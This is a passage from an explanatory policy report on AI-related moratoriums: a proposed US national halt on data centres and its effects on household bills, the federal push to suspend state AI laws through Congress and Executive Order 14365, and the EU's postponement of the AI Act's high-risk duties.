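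One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind the next. The conditions are therefore a bargaining position, and most of them have little to do with how data centres affect their neighbours. A developer that paid for every power line and used no fresh water would still have to wait for Congress to decide how to license AI and distribute its profits.

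Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and agreements with utilities, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. The United States itself has no such laws, so the ban would probably cover most of the world at first. The bill sets no fines or prison terms for building despite the halt.

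### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

In the summer the idea had little support in Washington, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). The elections of 3 November made it harder to ignore. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, in which voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026 and favoured tighter control in 46. Lawmakers who had most strongly backed faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats, according to a *Newsweek* analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). That doesn't show they lost because of data centres, since the same election gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. The ballot results are more direct evidence of voters' views, but they come mostly from places where people were already fighting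 over a project.

On 17 November, House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill at an event outside the Capitol hosted by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, demanded "a nationwide moratorium on data centers". Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke mostly about local effects such as energy prices, a strained grid, and dirty air and water. Two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call.

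Josh Hawley of Missouri had already become the first Republican senator to ask for a federal halt, in a post on X listing what his party should do before it lost its majority. His spokesperson said the halt should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing no electricity rate increases, according to a *Washington Examiner* article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Hawley also worries about AI itself, and has investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But his condition for ending the halt concerns only electricity rates, so Congress could meet it with a single law, while Sanders's halt would continue.

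In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan warned against counting everyone who is angry about data centres as a supporter of either plan. He argued that many people want the industry held to account but are not ready to stop construction nationwide. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, for instance, supports local halts. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, cites polling in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own communities, but that figure does not show how many oppose them everywhere.

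### State and local halts

Local governments have gone much further than Congress. A University of Virginia lab found more than 300 local moratoriums on data centres in force across 45 states in early November, according to *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026). The most common length is one year. Councils passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but the lab had found only 28 for September. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher total, partly because it includes outright bans.

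New York has the first statewide halt. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 of 14 July stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order lasts until the state completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no deadline. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete, those that need only local permits, and data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. The legislature had earlier passed a one-year halt with a threshold of 20 megawatts. That bill, which Hochul had not signed by August, would also put data centres in separate classes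 for electricity and water rates.

Maine was nearly the first state to halt large new data centres. In April its legislature voted to freeze approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) says the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support. Texas took a narrower approach and, McGuireWoods reported in August, halted new grid connections for data centres pending an audit by ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid.

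These halts don't depend on the new majority in Congress. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December speeds up federal permitting for infrastructure, but data centres rarely need federal permits, so Hunter expects states and localities to keep most of the power over data centres.

### How a data centre can raise a household's bill

American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the Pew Research Center reported a projected rise of 133 percent by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Average demand would rise from about 21 gigawatts to almost 49.

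New data centres can raise household electricity bills in three ways. Grid operators call on cheaper power plants first, so extra demand brings costlier plants into use and raises the wholesale price for every buyer. In some regions, utilities also pay plants to be available at peak times, and those payments rise sharply when spare capacity runs short. Finally, a utility may have to build lines and substations to serve a data centre, and regulators usually let it recover the cost, with a profit, from all its customers. If the data centre's payments fall short, or the company abandons the project, households cover part of the difference.

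A large new customer can also lower bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $100 million in fixed costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If serving it adds $400 million, the average rises to about 11.7 cents, unless the data centre pays the extra itself.

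The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. They counted all growth in demand, including growth unrelated to data centres.

However, more recent figures from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., are strong evidence that data centres can raise costs for other customers when supply is tight. PJM's price for guaranteed capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to about $270 for the year beginning in June 2025, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the capacity auction without demand from existing and expected data centres, and attributed $9.3 billion of the total to them. Households pay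 only a share of this, so it is not an estimate of any family's bill.

The two findings are compatible if the earlier growth mostly used spare grid capacity and the later growth exceeded it. The effect on bills would then depend on how much spare capacity the local grid has, and a uniform national halt would block some projects that would have lowered bills. Better data would help to identify those projects, but Brookings notes that estimates of data centres' effects vary widely because companies do not disclose the relevant figures.

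### Whether building simply moves

A company that meets a halt in one county can build in the next. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. McGuireWoods puts the value of blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion, but its figure covers other local restrictions as well as bans. Brookings concludes that local halts won't slow data centre growth nationally.

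A project that moves elsewhere satisfies a town that only wants to avoid the noise, but it doesn't slow AI, and advocates of a federal halt treat this as a reason for one national rule. Under a national rule, construction could move abroad. Trump has said of the campaign against data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026), and Brookings finds the same fear of falling behind among Democrats. The bill's sponsors respond to this concern with an export ban, which would make it harder for other countries to build with American hardware but couldn't stop a country that makes its own chips.

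### Jobs and tax revenue

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that a state with a moratorium may lose long-term investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue (*How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, Commercial Property Executive). Maine's veto shows that some communities want these projects, and a national halt would override their wishes.

Advocates reply that communities often can't tell what they are being offered. Developers negotiate in secret, and residents complain that promises of jobs are hard to enforce. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia visited the site of a planned OpenAI data centre in August and then called for a statewide halt. He would lift it only for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and involve neither non-disclosure agreements nor "sweetheart deals" for developers. A town that wanted a data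 centre could still have one on those terms. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also give communities the final say, but only after Congress has passed all the other measures the bill calls for.

### Making developers pay instead

If the problem is that households pay for power lines built for data centres, lawmakers can charge the developers instead and let construction continue. Hasan prefers this to a national halt, which he calls "a blunt and economically costly response". Congress has several versions of this approach to choose from.

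Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act in February 2026. It would require data centres to supply their own power and disclose how much they use. Edwards reports that it would keep new facilities of 20 megawatts or more off the grid, whereas the separate GRID Savings Act would let those of 150 megawatts or more connect if they covered the associated costs. In December, Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan proposed a federal permit for data centres. Approval would depend partly on the developer paying for generation, transmission and environmental damage, and nearby residents could comment before the decision (Edwards, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, 2026).

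These rules fit the household-cost argument better than a halt does, because they leave harmless projects alone. But advocates of a halt can point out that none of them is law. The bill that got furthest, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would only have made state regulators consider charging data centres for the costs they cause. The House passed it by a wide margin, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), but Senate Democrats blocked it in September, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". Until a stronger rule passes, new data centres will keep connecting to the grid, and the costs of a substation are hard to undo once a utility has built it. That is a good argument for a short halt where the grid is already strained.

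A data centre that generates its own power to spare its neighbours higher electricity bills may worsen their air quality unless the law also limits its emissions. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran turbines to power a data centre, and residents who already faced high cancer risks feared the turbines would pollute their air. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued the company.

These payment rules would give Congress no leverage over AI, and they might weaken the leverage the halt's sponsors have. The sponsors rely on public anger that is mostly about bills, water and noise. If Congress passed Hawley's guarantee against rate increases, he would have no further reason to support a halt, and many voters might agree with him. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would then have a smaller coalition behind their other demands, from product approval to the sharing of AI's profits.

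## The case for suspending state AI laws in the United States

The opposite kind of moratorium would suspend state AI laws and let AI development continue. Its American supporters argue that a company selling one product nationwide shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, that complying with them is hardest for small companies, and that ordinary law already punishes fraud and injury. Congress rejected the idea in 2025. President Trump then pursued it by executive order, using lawsuits and conditions on federal money, but had won little in court by December 2026.

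### Fifty sets of rules

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, called a suspension necessary for American leadership in AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* quotes Trump's November 2025 demand for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

Differing state laws are a burden partly because an AI developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. If California and Texas required different things of that model, the company would have to build two versions, give up one market or follow the stricter rule everywhere, in which case one state's legislature would in effect regulate AI in the other forty-nine.

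Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said in 2025 that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" because the laws share many concepts. He expected less agreement on AI, where lawmakers had proposed more than 1,000 bills in six months. That number overstates the burden because most bills never become law, but companies still have to track them in case they pass.

Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the country should consider "taking a time out to discuss it at a federal level". He added that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, the IAPP reported. The comparison supports only part of his case, because the European Union adopted a common law for its members, whereas the suspension then before Congress would not have replaced the state rules.

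At the same hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, denied that the measure was a favour to Big Tech and said it would help small companies succeed. Reading a new law and documenting compliance costs a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of ten thousand, so the small firm gives up a larger share of its revenue. But the benefit to small firms depends on which law is suspended. California's SB 53 covers only developers of very large models, so suspending it would relieve hardly any start-ups. Obernolte's argument would apply much better to a law on hiring software that covered every supplier.

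David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also objects to what some state laws require. In April 2026, he criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, writing that "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). If he is right, that is a reason to repeal or strike down Colorado's law, but not to suspend another state's rules on self-driving cars.

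### The 2025 attempt in Congress

The House passed its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214. The ban was one clause in a huge bill on taxes and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted it. The ban covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI. Shortly before the vote, Republicans exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, so that states could still prosecute people for using AI to make child sexual abuse material. The Rules Committee defeated an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the whole ban.

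Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a budget bill but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz's committee therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, so a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, asked the committee to clarify whether a state would lose access to the entire $42 billion broadband fund or only to a $500 million allocation. Divided equally among fifty states, the full fund would provide $840 million each and the smaller allocation $10 million each. California might well give up $10 million to keep its laws, but few states could afford to refuse $840 million.

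Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was among the doubters. Her state protects artists from unauthorised AI imitations of their voices and images, and she argued that Congress couldn't call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace such protections. She and Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for some laws on child safety and personal likeness, but she soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That result exaggerates the opposition, because the compromise had already collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal.

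The suspension would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). These ranged from bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) to rules for autonomous vehicles. The count indicates how broad the suspension would have been, but not how much money companies would have saved or how much protection people would have lost.

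*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republicans were considering adding the suspension to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed it because states were protecting consumers while no federal rules existed. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to take the lead because Washington had failed to produce suitable legislation. Congress passed the defence bill without the suspension.

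### A fraud statute and a deepfake law

Supporters of the 2025 clause stressed that it exempted laws treating AI like comparable technology. Obernolte told the House hearing that states would be "free" to punish fraud and deception under consumer protection laws that didn't target AI.

A state's fraud statute passes this test easily. If a company advertised its chatbot as a licensed therapist, the attorney general could sue under a general ban on deceptive business practices, just as if the company had lied about a human therapist's licence. States use these laws against AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe. Similar suits would probably have survived the 2025 suspension.

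Steve Elkins, a Democrat in Minnesota's House of Representatives, told the IAPP that the suspension would clearly halt the state's law on deepfakes in elections. The law covers synthetic recordings but not the same lie about a candidate printed on a leaflet. The House text exempted criminal penalties from the suspension, so a prosecutor could still have charged someone who made a deepfake video, but a candidate could not have used the law to seek a civil court order against it. The fraud statute is no substitute, since someone who posts a fake video of a candidate usually isn't selling anything.

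Minnesota could have tried to save its law by banning every fabricated recording of a candidate, however it was made. Such a ban would treat AI and other methods alike, but it would also restrict more speech and invite a First Amendment challenge.

Many laws fall between these two examples. Elkins wrote Minnesota's privacy law, which regulates profiling and "legally consequential decisions" without mentioning artificial intelligence. He thought the suspension would probably halt those provisions too. Collin Walke, a lawyer who worked on privacy legislation in Oklahoma's House, doubted that it would reach existing privacy laws. Elkins pointed out that companies profile consumers with methods from ordinary statistical regression to neural networks, and predicted that no judge or jury would be able to decide which of them count as AI. The suspension was supposed to spare companies legal uncertainty,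 but it could have led to years of litigation over which laws it covered.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to pressure the states while Congress works on a national standard, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

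Its main instrument is an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, told Duball that the department normally enforces a standard Congress has passed, but in this case "would be using litigation to create one".

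The order also requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. As far as federal law allows, states on the list would lose access to some of the money left in the $42 billion broadband programme after they pay to build networks. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state with an offending law could still receive a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. Such an agreement would suspend the law by contract, and a state could refuse it by going without the money.

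Section 8 of the order requires Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft may not displace otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The White House said separately, however, that it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

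| Step | Due date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April and backed its suit against Minnesota in August |
| List of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished when the department joined the Colorado case |
| Conditions on broadband money | 11 March 2026 | About $21 billion remained in September, and further guidance was not imminent |
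| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that alter AI output | 11 March 2026 | A proposed version appeared on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on disclosure rules | 90 days after the list | Cannot fall due until the list is out |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | The White House published a framework in March 2026, which Congress has not enacted |

### Results in court and in the states

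Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order criticises by name, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to the law firm Proskauer, this was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

Another firm, Barnes & Thornburg, explains that the federal complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional ban on discrimination by states. Colorado required companies to prevent their software from discriminating, but exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) argued that such laws "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint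 didn't mention the law's effects on other states. The department therefore did not use the case to test the argument that a national market can't function under fifty sets of rules.

By July, Colorado had repealed the rules. The federal intervention may have hastened the repeal but was not its only cause, since efforts to amend and delay the law were under way before xAI sued. The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless aimed its proposed policy at Colorado, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The commission enforces a federal ban on deceiving consumers. It argues that a company may break that ban by changing its model's answers to comply with a state law, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could be one such change, as Rozen and Godoy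 (2026) explain in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. The argument works only if state laws make models less truthful. Alexei Klestoff, a technology lawyer, had complained that a draft of the order included this claim with little or no explanation.

The second court case concerns a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate body parts to someone's picture. Companies face penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, claiming that the law restricts speech in violation of the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's promise to leave alone state laws that protect consumers and children.

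On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. But he ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue and had shown no irreparable harm. He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Minnesota can enforce its ban in the meantime, but other states can learn little from the ruling about whether similar bans would survive a prompt challenge.

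The federal government has also been slow to act on its threat to withhold money. In June the head of the agency that runs the broadband programme promised guidance on the unspent billions "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said it would not issue more guidance right away, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. States could still lose money over their AI laws, and the uncertainty may deter some from passing new ones.

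Trump's order has not deterred every state. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut enacted an AI law, as Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported in June. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make large developers hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent." State bills have become narrower, however, and fewer try to hold developers responsible for bias. Supporters of suspension might welcome that, but the order may not be the cause, because governors had begun vetoing or blocking broad AI bills before Trump signed it.

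### Product liability instead of approval

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for the industry to slow down, Sacks told them to go ahead without asking the government for anything. He argued that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the companies to agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed an antitrust exemption, which he said would let the companies form a cartel, and an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, market pressure and the prospect of lawsuits already discipline the companies.

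Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. Where liability is strict, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. Nobody has to predict which systems will be dangerous, and a company whose products hurt no one pays no damages. Sacks's worry about approval also has some basis. If approval came with a federal ceiling like the one for medical devices, an AI company might use it as a defense against lawsuits.

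However, product liability in the United States is mostly state law, made by fifty sets of courts and legislatures. Relying on it would leave part of the patchwork in place, and a badly drafted suspension could weaken the lawsuits Sacks counts on. The European Union will use both methods from 9 December 2026, applying strict liability to standalone software while keeping the AI Act's rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

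Both sides of this argument can cite a Florida case from 2025. A federal judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy, who died by suicide after conversations with the company's chatbot. The suit needed no special AI statute, as Sacks would expect. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the House hearing that similar applications were still multiplying and that "prevention is the cure" for many AI harms.

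### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. These controls must address cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should make sure their models don't hack other systems. Second, a separate internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.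 Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The companies had already taken or promised some of the same steps. The signatories conceded that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) shows disagreement over how much the accord has settled, with Amodei calling it "a start" and Sacks declaring that the companies were "accepting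 responsibility" for safety.

Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

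The accord might still have some legal force through state consumer law. If a company publicly promises outside audits and then quietly skips them, an attorney general could argue that it deceived its customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. But such a case would punish a company only for misleading people, so it could not be brought against a company that had promised nothing.

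### The gap without a federal rule

The accord also does little to replace the state laws that a suspension would halt. It concerns frontier models and severe risks, so it doesn't help a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software, or a political candidate whose opponents circulate a fake recording. Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, said of the 2025 suspension that there was "nothing to fall back on" and that it would reduce rights people already had. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote Texas's AI law, made the same complaint and considered Congress "quite a ways away" from a law that would protect his constituents.

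Supporters first answer that general law still applies, and that federal officials can enforce it too. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, separate from the one that challenges state laws, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Whether general law protects people well enough is disputed, but the deepfake example shows that it doesn't cover everything.

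Obernolte argued that state laws are one reason there is no federal law. He said state legislators feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had helped block a national privacy law to protect them. On this view, Congress should suspend state AI laws early, before many more states have laws to defend.

The privacy precedent shows that existing state laws can complicate a federal bargain, but it doesn't show that Congress would act if those laws were suspended. State rules also give companies a reason to accept federal ones. Under a ten-year suspension, a company that preferred no rules could have opposed every federal bill until the suspension expired. A much shorter suspension would weaken that incentive to stall, though people could still be harmed while it lasted.

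The administration has partly conceded the point by asking Congress for uniform federal rules. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would impose duties on large developers and halt state laws on model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Blackburn's 2025 objection is much weaker against such a plan, provided that the federal duties cover the same harms as the state laws they displace. For example, a federal rule on catastrophic risk would not replace a state law on deepfakes.

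## The case for postponing Europe's AI rules

The European Union has also suspended AI rules, in this case its own. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Its supporters argue that companies couldn't reasonably prove they met the requirements before the technical standards for doing so were finished.

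### Late standards

The AI Act sets out its high-risk requirements in general terms. A supplier of hiring software must look for bias in its data and make the system suitably accurate, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards meant to supply those details. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it then checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that its system meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise.

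A company can comply without a standard, but it must devise its own tests and hope that regulators accept them. Suppose a firm of 20 people sells software that ranks job applications. It compares the rejection rates of men and women and considers the gap acceptable. If a standard published a year later requires a different measure of bias, the firm may have to repeat the work.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and official sources give different dates for the next deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2025 and reports that the bodies missed that date too. The drafting committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. Even if the slides are right, companies would have received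 the standards in the month the duties began, before the Commission had finished reviewing them.

The slides attribute the delay to three causes: the work was technically difficult, participants from more than 20 countries had to agree, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well enough in public consultation to skip the final vote, the committee would leave any remaining comments for the next edition. The two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

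The first standard for the EU AI Act, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development that month.

National governments were also late in naming the authorities that enforce the Act and in approving the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems. A manufacturer that needs an outside certificate can't substitute its own tests, so a shortage of approved bodies could have kept its product off the market.

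### Industry's demand for two years

On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They included the leaders of Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral. The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* explains that the halt would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, due to start the following month, as well as those for high-risk systems. The executives argued that the complexity of EU rules threatened European AI developers and other industries' ability to use AI, and they wanted the Commission to simplify the rules during the halt.

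The next day a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said there would be "no grace period" and "no pause" (Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). The Commission's position was less final than he made it sound. A month earlier it had said it was open to a delay if the tools for compliance weren't ready (MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). In September another official, Yvo Volman, ruled out an "overall moratorium" on the Act (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025), which left room for a partial one.

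The duties for general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2025. In November the Commission proposed to delay mainly the high-risk duties, which still lacked technical standards. The missing standards would have been a poor reason to delay the whole Act, since a company doesn't need a technical standard to stop doing something the Act bans outright.

### From a movable date to a fixed one

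The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. As Niestadt (2026) describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the start date would have depended on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. The duties would have applied six months after that confirmation to the uses listed in the Act and 12 months after it to AI in regulated products. Without confirmation, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027, for example, a new hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 September, three months before the final date.

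Businesses disagreed about this design. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to start only once the standards were ready. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year between the two. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also chose fixed dates, and so did the responsible committees of the European Parliament.

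A fixed date is easier to plan for. It also gives nobody a reason to draft the standards slowly. Under the Commission's design, a company with experts on the standards committee could have gained a few months from each delay, though there is no evidence that companies held up the work on purpose. But a fixed date is not tied to the completion of the standards, whose lateness was the reason lawmakers granted the delay. If the standards are ready early, the public must still wait for the duties to apply, and if they are late again, companies will face the same difficulty in December 2027 as they did in 2026.

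The Commission estimated that its whole proposal could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, though it carried out no separate impact assessment. Postponing the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of this. More than half of the maximum saving came from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which was unrelated to the delay in standards. The final law keeps a weaker version of that duty, so the saving will probably be smaller.

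Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the liberal Renew Europe group and several groups on the right complained that the law didn't simplify enough. The Greens and The Left replied that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the AI Act.

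| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
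| Marking of AI-generated content by newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### What stayed and what lawmakers added

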